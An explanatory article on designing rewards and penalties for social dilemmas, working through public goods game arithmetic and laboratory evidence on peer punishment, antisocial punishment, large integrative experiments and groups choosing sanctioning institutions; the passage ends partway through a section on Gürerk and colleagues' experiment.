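# Designing incentives for prosocial behaviour when people and artificial agents maximise their own payoff

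## Social dilemmas and the arithmetic of rewards and penalties

Incentive design is the study of rules, such as rewards, penalties, prices and contracts, that make it worthwhile for self-interested players to do what benefits a group. The usual test case is a player who cares only about their own payoff, which is the tokens, money or points they receive from an outcome. Economists and political scientists have applied the idea to crime, traffic, pollution and charity for decades. Computer scientists have more recently applied it to software agents, because a program trained to maximise a score behaves much like the self-interested player of economic theory.

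The underlying problem is the social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Theorists usually study it through the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which can have any number of players.

### The two games

A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the usual account credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tested it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation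 in 1950. Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain it to an audience of psychologists. The ranking of the four payoffs defines the game. Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and does worst by cooperating while the other defects.

In the public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, whoever contributed. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player's payoff is

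20 − own contribution + (1.6 × total contributions ÷ 4)

or, in general, endowment minus contribution, plus the multiplier times total contributions divided by group size. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used exactly these numbers in their laboratory, and Giamattei and Llavador (2020), in *Public goods game*, use them again in a version for classrooms.

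Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, including the one who put it there. This is the marginal per capita return, the multiplier divided by the group size. Fehr and Gächter give the condition for a dilemma: the return must be below 1, while the return times the number of players must be above 1. Here the figures are 0.4 and 1.6. A contributor loses 0.6 on each token and the other three gain 1.2 between them, so the group comes out 0.6 ahead. (That the private loss and the group's gain are both 0.6 is an accident of these numbers.)

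If each player gives either everything or nothing, the game has these outcomes:

| Number contributing 20 tokens | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Free-riding means taking a share of a common benefit without contributing to it. A free-rider among three contributors ends with 44 tokens, and a contributor among three free-riders ends with 8. Everyone ends with 32 if all four contribute and 20 if nobody does. These payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

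A player always earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. If none of the other three contributes, the player gets 20 by keeping and 8 by contributing. If all three contribute, the player gets 44 by keeping and 32 by contributing. Game theorists say that one choice strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. A payoff maximiser can reject a dominated choice without predicting how the other players will act.

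A Nash equilibrium, a weaker idea, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest a test in which all the players announce their choices at once and we ask whether anyone would want to reconsider. If all four announce that they will contribute, each wants to switch to keeping their tokens, which would earn them 44 instead of 32. If all four announce that they will keep everything, nobody wants to switch, because contributing alone would earn them 8 instead of 20. Universal free-riding is the only equilibrium of this game, and it leaves the group 48 tokens poorer than if everyone contributed.

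The designer must change the payoffs until cooperation is an equilibrium. Holt and Roth give the example of the American market for newly qualified doctors. In the 1940s, hospitals competed by hiring students earlier and earlier, until they were recruiting more than a year before graduation. A central clearinghouse that matches doctors to hospitals can stop this race if its rules make taking part an equilibrium. Holt and Roth were more doubtful about a moratorium that American judges had just tried against the same race for law clerks, because a moratorium alone doesn't remove each judge's incentive to hire early.

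### How large the incentive has to be

Consider one token. A player who keeps it has 1, and a player who contributes it gets back 0.4, so withholding gains 0.6. Suppose an institution, meaning a third party or shared body that pays rewards or imposes penalties under a rule, charges a fine f for each withheld token and detects the withholding with probability q. Withholding then costs q × f on average, and a payoff maximiser contributes only if

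q × f > 0.6.

If an inspector checks one of the four players at random each round, q = 0.25 and the fine must exceed 2.4 tokens per token withheld. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, makes the same calculation in dollars. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters roughly as much as a $100 fine that is certain to be imposed.

Inspections cost money and raising a fine does not. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, showed that the cheapest policy is therefore to inspect almost nobody and fine those caught very heavily, if offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. The policy fails for people who enjoy a gamble, because cutting the chance of detection loses more deterrence than a proportionate rise in the fine restores. Becker thought the common view among judges, that certainty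 deters more than severity, implied that offenders enjoy a gamble.

The token game sets a stricter limit on how far larger fines can make up for less frequent detection. At a detection probability of q = 0.25, deterring a player from withholding all 20 tokens takes a fine of more than 48, but no player can earn more than 44 in a round. If the institution can take only what the player earned in that round, it has to catch a full free-rider more than 27% of the time when all the others contribute fully, and more than 60% of the time when nobody else contributes. It therefore has to catch free-riders most often at the start, when cooperation is lowest.

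Stigler warns that penalties must grow with the offence, because a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well take $5,000. This is why the fine here is per token. A flat fine of 24 tokens for any shortfall, at q = 0.25, averages 6. That deters someone from holding back five tokens, which gains 3, but not all twenty, which gains 12. Stigler also cautions that punishing the innocent shrinks the difference between obeying and disobeying. If the inspector wrongly records contributed tokens as missing 5% of the time, withholding a token raises the expected fine by only (0.25 − 0.05) × f, so f must exceed 3 rather than 2.4.

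If the institution pays a reward of r for each contributed token, r must exceed 0.6 for a payoff-maximising player to contribute. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, proved that, in general, only the sum of reward and penalty matters to the decision, so a reward of 0.3 combined with an expected fine of 0.4 would work as well as a reward or an expected fine of 0.7 alone.

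### Who pays, and when

Rewards and penalties are very different for whoever supplies them, though. Oliver points out that rewards go to those who cooperate and penalties to those who do not. If k people out of n cooperate and the incentive is worth M to each, the supplier gives out M × k in rewards or imposes M × (n − k) in penalties. In the token game, M must be slightly more than 12 (0.6 for each of 20 tokens). If a reward gets all four players to cooperate, the supplier therefore pays a little over 48 tokens every round for as long as cooperation lasts. If a penalty achieves this, nobody incurs it, and the supplier pays only for the monitoring that keeps the threat credible.

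If rewarding and punishing cost the same per head, rewarding every cooperator costs as much as punishing every defector when exactly half the group cooperates. The costs per head can differ, however. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) gives rewards an efficiency of a and punishments an efficiency of b, so changing a player's payoff by θ costs the institution θ/a or θ/b, respectively. Suppose one token spent on rewarding adds one to the target's payoff, while one spent on punishing removes three. In a group of four, the total costs are then equal when there is one cooperator, and punishing is cheaper when there are more.

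Oliver concluded from this that rewards suit causes that need only a few people, such as lobbying or publishing a newsletter, while penalties suit those that need nearly everyone, such as strikes and vaccination. But penalties tend to be unstable. Once almost everyone complies, the enforcer can save money by enforcing less, so compliance slips and enforcement has to start again. In the token game, an institution that inspects every two rounds instead of every round halves q, and a fine of 2.5 that was just large enough becomes too small.

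The 48 tokens are a transfer within the group, not a loss to it. Suppose the institution raises them by charging every player 12 tokens, regardless of what they do, and pays them out as rewards. Each contributor pays 12, receives 12, and ends the round with the same 32 as before. Fines are transfers in the other direction, and Becker put their social cost at about zero, apart from the cost of collection. Prison has a net cost because the prisoner loses earnings and everyone else pays for guards. Some laboratory sanctions also have a net cost. *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, by Sefton, Shupp and Walker, contrasts rewards that transfer tokens between participants with sanctions that cost both the person imposing them and the person sanctioned.

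### Three ways to judge a scheme

A scheme can be judged by how much cooperation it produces, how much the institution spends, and net welfare, which is the group's total payoff minus the scheme's costs. These three measures can rank schemes differently.

Suppose contributors can prove what they gave at no cost, and a reward gives them a reason to do so, while catching free-riders requires an inspector who uses up 10 tokens a round. Both the reward and the penalty lead members to contribute all 80 tokens. The penalty costs the institution 10 tokens and the reward costs it 48, so an institution minimising its own spending would choose the penalty. Yet net welfare is 128 tokens under the reward and 118 under the penalty, because the reward money stays in the group while inspection uses up 10 tokens. If inspection used up 60 tokens, the penalty would still produce full cooperation but would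 leave the group with 68 tokens, fewer than the 80 it had with no scheme and no cooperation.

Researchers design incentives for different goals. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) seeks the smallest budget that guarantees a chosen level of cooperation, but that budget may not make the group as well off as possible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, cooperation became stable in experiments with costly punishment, but the net gain was low and appeared only after many rounds.

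More cooperation is not always better, even when it is free. In the token game every extra contribution adds to the total, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of a shared pasture, where cooperating means keeping one's cow off the grass. The pasture can feed some cows without harm, so an incentive strong enough to keep all of them away wastes grass.

Becker and Stigler also disagreed about whose payoffs belong in the total. Becker counted the offender's gain as a gain to society, but Stigler saw no evidence that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. Stigler's objection is persuasive for arson but much weaker for a free-rider who keeps tokens that were theirs to begin with. Net welfare in the token game counts everyone's payoffs.

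### Gaming, and the problem of who pays the inspector

The analysis so far has assumed that the institution observes actual contributions. Usually it sees only a record of them, such as a receipt, a meter reading or a form. Gaming means collecting a reward or avoiding a penalty without producing the intended benefit.

Suppose the reward is 0.7 for each recorded token, and a player can forge the record for nothing. An honest contribution costs 0.6 per token and a forged one costs zero, while both earn 0.7, so all four players forge. The institution records full cooperation and pays out 56 tokens, but the pot is empty and net welfare is still 80. If forging takes effort worth 0.2 per token, players still prefer it to contributing honestly, and the 16 tokens of wasted effort reduce net welfare to 64. A payoff maximiser compares the cost of forging with the cost of contributing, and raising the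 reward does not help because it raises the return on both equally.

Institutions have an incentive to make their own records look good. Stigler noted that the US Federal Trade Commission accounted for its work on fur and textile labels in fiscal 1966 by reporting 12,625 plants inspected and 213 cases settled. These numbers measure activity, not how much more truthful the labels became. An agency whose budget depends on such numbers has a reason to inspect whatever is quickest to inspect.

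Someone then has to pay for enforcement, which is itself a public good. Second-order free-riders benefit from the punishment of free-riders but leave others to pay for it. Suppose hiring an inspector brings about full cooperation, which gains each player 12 tokens before the inspector is paid. If the inspector costs 10 tokens, one player could sensibly pay the full cost, though each would rather that another did. If the inspector costs 20, nobody will pay alone, and the group forgoes a net gain of 28. In Oliver's analysis, supplying the incentive can be rational where contributing directly is not, but this is not guaranteed. Groups have found ways round the problem, including handing enforcement to an authority that everyone funds.

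### The payoff maximiser as a design assumption

All of these thresholds assume the standard model described by Fehr and Gächter, in which people pursue only their own material payoff and can reason backwards from the end of a game to its beginning. Designers have a good reason to assume this, since a rule that works on the most selfish player does not depend on anyone's goodwill. But the model is only partly right about people. In Fehr and Gächter's games without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the final round, while a sizeable minority still gave something.

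We can allow for such people by adding a term v, the value in tokens that a player places on contributing one token for its own sake, from solidarity or a sense of duty. The player now contributes if q × f + v > 0.6, so someone with v = 0.7 needs no fine. Oliver treats ideology in roughly this way, as something that can partly replace rewards and penalties.

However, the fine may itself lower v. Oliver observed that people who have been punished often turn hostile and may come to dislike benefiting those who punished them. If an expected fine of 0.3 lowers that player's v from 0.7 to 0.1, their sum is 0.4, and the player, who used to contribute without a fine, stops contributing.

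## Letting players fine one another: the peer punishment experiments

A group without an inspector can let its members punish each other. In peer punishment, players see what everyone contributed and can then spend their own tokens to reduce someone else's payoff. The standard model predicts that this will fail because of second-order free-riding. If all players maximise their own payoff, each leaves the punishing to others, so the threat of punishment isn't credible and everyone free-rides as before.

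Fehr and Gächter tested that prediction on 112 students in early 1996, and it failed.

### The original experiments

The students played the four-player token game for ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and some sessions reversed the order. "Partners" stayed in the same group throughout, while "strangers" joined a new, randomly chosen group every round.

After each round of contributions, players could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Every point took 10% off the target's earnings for that round. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point, 9 for five and 30 for ten. Players never learned who had punished them, and the screen listed the other players in a random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a grudge.

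Selfish players who reason backwards start from round ten. Punishing then brings no future benefit, so nobody punishes and nobody contributes. Round nine therefore can't influence round ten, so the same argument applies to it, and so on back to the first round. The model predicts zero contributions with or without punishment. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
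|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed everything they had. The results for strangers are more informative, because a punisher had little to gain from a target's later contributions. With 24 people in a session, punisher and target had only a 13% chance of being in the same group in the next round.

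Punishment fell mainly on low contributors. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 tokens but loses 68% of them to punishment, keeping about 14. Contributing would have earned 32, so even a selfish player does best by contributing. Peer punishment can therefore work with selfish contributors, but only if some people will punish at their own expense.

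Punishment is also wasteful. Suppose the three contributors assign two, two and three points to the free-rider. They pay 8 tokens between them and the free-rider loses about 31. The group's total falls from 116 tokens to 77, which is less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Partners contributed 9.5 more tokens each when punishment was possible, which adds about 23 tokens to the group's total per round. One punishment of this size cancels the gain from 1.7 rounds, so the group profits only if the threat soon makes punishment rare.

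In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter simplified the price of punishment, so that a player gave up one unit to take three from another. Contributions again rose over time with punishment and fell without it, according to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*.

### Why contributions decay without punishment

The decline in contributions is one of the most reliable results in the field. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment in which players at first contributed an average of 40% to 60% of their tokens. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing. Researchers disagree about the cause because they disagree about whether most people are payoff maximisers.

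One explanation for the decline in contributions is conditional cooperation, meaning that people contribute if others do. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to an imperfect version of this, in which many people are willing to contribute but want to give somewhat less than others. Suppose everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. If each person starts by giving 10 tokens, each gives 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and only 1.3 in the tenth, although nobody's preferences have changed.

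Punishment would stop this decline in cooperation by disciplining the selfish players, which gives the conditional cooperators a reason to keep cooperating. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation if they can punish, while a minority of selfish players is enough to prevent it if they cannot be punished.

Burton-Chellew and West argue instead that players start out unsure which choice earns most and learn from their payoffs that keeping the tokens does. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that they analysed 237 public goods games and found that people came to free-ride sooner where it was easier to learn that free-riding earned most.

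Experiments with computer players can separate learning from reactions to other people. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, researchers grouped people with programs that chose at random and never learned. The people still moved towards the choice that maximised their income, even in groups of 12, and even when each contributed token returned 0.8 to its owner, a loss of only 0.2. Disappointment with the other players can hardly explain this, as the programs were not responding to anyone.

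People can learn this way, but that doesn't prove that learning drives the whole decline among human players. According to *The stability of conditional cooperation*, cooperation rarely disappears altogether. And when Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped before anyone had had a chance to punish, which is too abrupt a change for trial and error to explain. In the partner groups, contributions jumped to a higher level than in the first round. The fresh start may account for part of this, but the players also seem to have understood the game well enough to anticipate punishment. A clever payoff maximiser would anticipate it too, so the jump is better evidence against confusion than against selfishness.

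The two explanations differ on whether words alone can sustain cooperation. If people mostly learn from payoffs, they should eventually ignore criticism that doesn't lower their earnings, and *Expressed disapproval* argues that they do. But in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) got high cooperation over many rounds without punishment, from a simple message appealing to players' goodwill. A mixture of selfish learners and conditional cooperators seems to fit the evidence better than either type alone.

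### Punishing the cooperators

Fehr and Gächter's students mostly punished free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, showed that this isn't true everywhere. They ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using fixed groups of four, ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Average contributions in nine of the cities were:

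| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Students in Boston and Athens had the same power to punish but used it differently. Antisocial punishment (punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher) was rare in some cities, but in others players punished cooperators as harshly as free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16.

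Fining contributors directly weakens the incentive to contribute, because a free-rider who expects a fine either way has less to gain by changing. Herrmann and colleagues found that, where this antisocial punishment was common, low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received.

Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players couldn't see who had punished them, but could guess that it was a high contributor. After being punished, they spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round, and the effect was clear in seven individual cities. Rivalry is another possible motive. Spending one token to remove three gains the punisher two tokens relative to the target, so a player who wants to finish first has a reason to punish anybody. Neither motive fits a payoff maximiser, who would keep the token, so people's departures from self-interest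 can harm the group as well as help it.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. These correlations come from 15 countries, each represented by one group of students (two for Switzerland), so they can't separate the effect of law or civic norms from other national differences.

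Outside a laboratory, people often know who punished them and can retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) gave players that opportunity. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those in which nobody could punish.

The threat of retaliation would make punishers hesitate. Suppose that both punishment and retaliation remove three tokens for each one spent. A cooperator spends 3 tokens to take 9 from a free-rider, who then spends 2 to take 6 back. Retaliation has tripled the cooperator's loss from 3 tokens to 9, and disciplining one person has cost the group 20 tokens. Retaliating also costs the free-rider tokens, so a selfish player wouldn't do it in the last round. In earlier rounds it could be profitable if it deterred the cooperator from punishing the free-rider again.

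### Whether punishment pays

A scheme that raises contributions can still lower net welfare. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) examined this with 104 participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the same two players had a 75% chance of playing another. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit so that the other gained 2, or defect, taking 1 unit from the other. Some participants could also punish, which cost them 1 unit and the other player 4. In a second version, cooperating gave the other player 3 units instead of 2.

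The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. It had no significant effect on average payoffs in either version, because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from cooperation. In the first version, each cooperative move adds 1 unit to the pair's joint payoff and each punishment destroys 5. The extra cooperation therefore added about 0.31 units per move, while punishment, at 7.6% of moves, removed about 0.38. In the second version, the extra cooperation added about 0.33 units and punishment removed about 0.29.

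Individual players who punished did badly. In the first version, the five highest-earning players never punished. Successful players tended to answer defection with defection, while the lowest earners tended to punish. Dreber and colleagues concluded that punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other purposes, such as establishing dominance.

*When Punishment Pays* objects to studying punishment in pairs, because with only two players, refusing to cooperate already punishes the right person. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts the cooperators as much as the free-riders, and a targeted fine avoids this. The paper also points out that Dreber and colleagues made punishment a substitute for cooperating, whereas players in most experiments contribute first and punish afterwards. Both points limit how far the result applies to public goods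 games, but the individual punisher still pays for a benefit that the group shares.

Peer punishment may benefit groups more in longer games. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) extended the game to 50 rounds and reported long-run benefits from punishment. Groups pay for most of their punishment early, while players are learning what others will punish, and can benefit from the resulting cooperation for the rest of the game. A ten-round experiment may end just as those benefits begin. Engelmann and Nikiforakis were less convinced that this holds when players can retaliate. They cited evolutionary models in which retaliation makes peer punishment less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run.

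In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) gave players the option to punish one another, to reward one another, both or neither. The 192 participants stayed in the same groups of four for up to 50 rounds, according to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did and left the groups with higher total earnings. When players had both options, rewarding increased contributions and payoffs, while punishing had no effect on contributions and reduced payoffs.

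This result is awkward for defenders of punishment because the games were as long as those in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found benefits. But players can game peer rewards. If a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, two players can profit by rewarding each other every round without contributing anything to the public good. High total earnings in a reward experiment therefore don't necessarily mean that the public good was well funded.

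### One experiment with 360 versions of the game

By 2026 this literature had grown to more than 2,500 papers, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most experimenters had varied one or two features of the game and held the others constant. When one study found that punishment helped and another found that it hurt, the two might differ in group size, game length, the price of punishment and half a dozen other features, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

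Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features at once across 360 experimental conditions, in which 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions. The team's 2025 preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, gives the detailed results and has the same sample and the same largest gain and loss as the journal version.

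Groups had between 2 and 20 players, games lasted between 1 and 30 rounds, and the marginal per capita return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. In some games players could chat, reward each other, or see what others had earned. In some they could contribute any amount, and in others they had to contribute everything or nothing. One coin spent on punishment removed between one and four coins from the target. The researchers also varied the framing without changing the payoffs. In an "opt-in" game, players started with their coins in a private account and decided how many to contribute. In an "opt-out" game, the coins started in the public fund and players decided how many to withdraw.

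Each experiment was a pair of games with the same settings, except that players could punish in only one of them. In the first wave, the researchers spread 320 conditions evenly over the possible combinations of settings and ran each condition once. This covered many combinations but measured each one imprecisely. In the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random, registered them in advance, and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

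Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' coins in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. To compare earnings across such different games, the researchers used normalised efficiency:

(group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes fully − earnings if nobody contributes)

Both benchmarks assume that nobody punishes or rewards. In the token game, a group total of 80 scores 0 and one of 128 scores 1. Three contributors and an unpunished free-rider together earn 116 and score 0.75. After the punishment described earlier, their total falls to 77 and their score to −0.06, which is worse than that of a group that never cooperated.

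Average normalised efficiency fell from 0.71 without punishment to 0.63 with it. For the four players in the token game, that would mean about 110 tokens per round instead of 114. If nobody punishes or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of coins contributed, so contributions of 80% should have produced about 0.80. Sanctions used up roughly a sixth of the possible gain from cooperation, more than twice what the extra contributions added. The second wave showed a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

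Players here contributed 73% of their coins without punishment, which is unusually high. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, strangers contributed 19% without punishment and partners 38%. The high starting level left little to gain from enforcement, which may be one reason why the average effect was negative. Groups that begin with widespread free-riding could benefit more.

The effect of punishment also varied widely around the averages. In the first wave, the researchers grouped similar settings into 20 clusters. Punishment raised efficiency by 43% in the best cluster (from 0.56 to 0.80) and cut it by 44% in the worst (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 29% gain (from 0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (from 0.72 to 0.40). The 29% gain is safer to quote than the 43% gain because the second wave measured individual settings more precisely.

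Even that range probably exaggerates the true spread, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates tend to be extreme partly by chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that real differences between settings accounted for 34% of the variation in the first wave and 37% in the second, with the rest due to sampling error. Their tests still indicate that the settings matter, but a designer should not expect a 44% loss to recur exactly.

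### Predicting when punishment will help

If the differences follow a pattern, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the 20 new pairs in the second. For each pair, the models used the settings and the group earnings without punishment to predict the earnings with punishment. An organiser who knows how a group behaves now and is considering whether to let its members fine each other faces the same task.

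The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. It included the product of every pair of settings, so the effect of game length, for instance, could depend on whether players could chat. The researchers scored predictions with an out-of-sample R-squared:

1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the first-wave average)

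A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the constant guess scores 0. The elastic net scored 0.53, compared with 0.02 for the averaged forecasts of 53 academics and 0.05 for those of 500 laypeople. None of the 553 individuals beat the elastic net.

That result is embarrassing for a field with thousands of papers, though there are mitigating circumstances. Only six of the academics had written papers on public goods games, and the other 47 came from a general forecasting platform for social science. The model was trained on hundreds of games with similar participants, an advantage the forecasters presumably lacked. There were also only 20 test settings, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage just includes zero against the experts and just excludes it against the laypeople.

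To find out which settings the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one setting at a time across the test experiments and measured how much the prediction error increased. The error rose by 60% when they shuffled whether players could communicate, and by 18% when they shuffled opt-in or opt-out framing, the next most important setting. Other settings had smaller effects, including game length (11.5%) and the availability of rewards (4.6%). The preprint describes the effect of rewards as consistently positive, but the journal abstract doesn't list rewards among the important factors.

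Communication seems to make punishment itself work better. Groups that can talk usually cooperate more anyway, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the model already included how much each group earned without punishment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players use the chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and to coordinate their fines, so that they avoid excessive punishment and retaliation. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

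Selfish players should ignore chat in a game with a known last round, because talking changes nobody's payoffs and the game imposes no penalty for breaking a promise to contribute or to punish. Chat's large effect is another sign that many participants cared about agreements or about what others thought of them. But even selfish players can use talk to coordinate when they don't know when the game will end.

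Communication also complicates the argument that punishment is beneficial in the long run, because longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate. This effect was weaker when they could see each other's earnings. A group that settles on a norm early can benefit from it for the remaining rounds. Without a way to agree, extra rounds may only give players more chances to fine one another. The games lasted at most 30 rounds, though, so they would not reveal benefits that take longer to appear.

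Framing had a less intuitive effect. Starting with the coins in the public fund made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or none of them. Nobody seems to have a good theory of this yet.

The cost and impact of punishment hardly mattered to the predictions, although much of the earlier research had concentrated on them. Dreber and colleagues had chosen a ratio of four to one because an earlier experiment suggested that it promoted cooperation better than other ratios. Punishment should deter free-riders more when each coin spent removes four coins rather than one. But it also destroys more each time someone uses it, and the two effects could cancel in the group's net earnings. Alsobay and colleagues also suggest that the context may matter more than the mechanics of punishment, or that the model may have fitted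 accidental patterns in the first wave that did not carry over to the second.

The study recruited 6,496 participants through Prolific and 604 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and they played for small sums against people they could not see. Almaatouq, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that there is a large gap between such games and real problems like vaccination or recycling, and advised policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about. The 14 features also describe only the rules of the game, not the players. Herrmann and colleagues' students in Boston and Athens played under identical rules, so a model given only those rules would have to predict the same effect of punishment in both cities, unless it could infer the difference from how the students behaved without punishment. Without punishment, the Boston group contributed 9.3 tokens and the Athens group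 6.4, which is little basis for predicting that punishment would nearly double the first figure and slightly lower the second.

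## Letting groups choose an authority that punishes

Students in Boston nearly doubled their contributions because some of them paid to fine free-riders. But punishment is itself a public good, as Price et al. (2002) point out, so people who leave the fining to others, called second-order free-riders, should end up better off than those who punish.

Suppose three players in the token game each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. Two of the contributors then spend 4 tokens each to punish the free-rider, who loses 3 tokens for every token spent.

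| Player | Before punishment | Spends on punishing | Loses to punishment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor who punishes | 24 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Contributor who does not punish | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Free-rider | 44 | 0 | 24 | 20 |

The free-rider would have earned 32 tokens by contributing, so suppose they contribute in the next round and everyone earns 32. Over the two rounds, each punisher earns 52 tokens and the contributor who never punished earns 56. If one punisher notices this and stops punishing, a free-rider loses only 12 tokens and keeps 32, the same as they would have earned by contributing. If both stop, a free-rider earns 12 tokens more than they would have by contributing.

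The group could also fine contributors who fail to punish, but *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) points out two problems. Imposing those fines also lowers a player's own payoff, so some players will leave it to others. These third-order free-riders would need to be fined in turn, and the problem repeats at every level. Also, when everyone contributes, nobody needs punishing, so players who would punish look the same as those who wouldn't. Those who wouldn't can become more common unnoticed until a free-rider appears and goes unpunished.

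In the first experiment on punishment in public goods games, in 1986, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let players pay into a punishment fund before they decided what to contribute to the public good. This avoids the second problem, because a player who doesn't pay into the fund is identifiable even if everyone goes on to contribute. Ramalingam et al. (2014), in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*, describe this as voluntary funding of a sanctioning institution. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, counts Yamagishi's study among those in which sanctions raised cooperation. In these studies, though, the experimenter imposed the sanctions, and players couldn't leave for a group with different rules.

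### Moving to the group with sanctions

In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. They divided 84 participants into seven populations of 12, which played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose a group and then played a public goods game with the others who had chosen it. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. After each round, players saw the contributions and earnings of everybody in both groups, without names.

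The sanctioning group used the same peer punishment as the previous experiments, with no police or leader, but players could now leave the group.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average payoff, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, final round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, final round | 19.4 | 0 |

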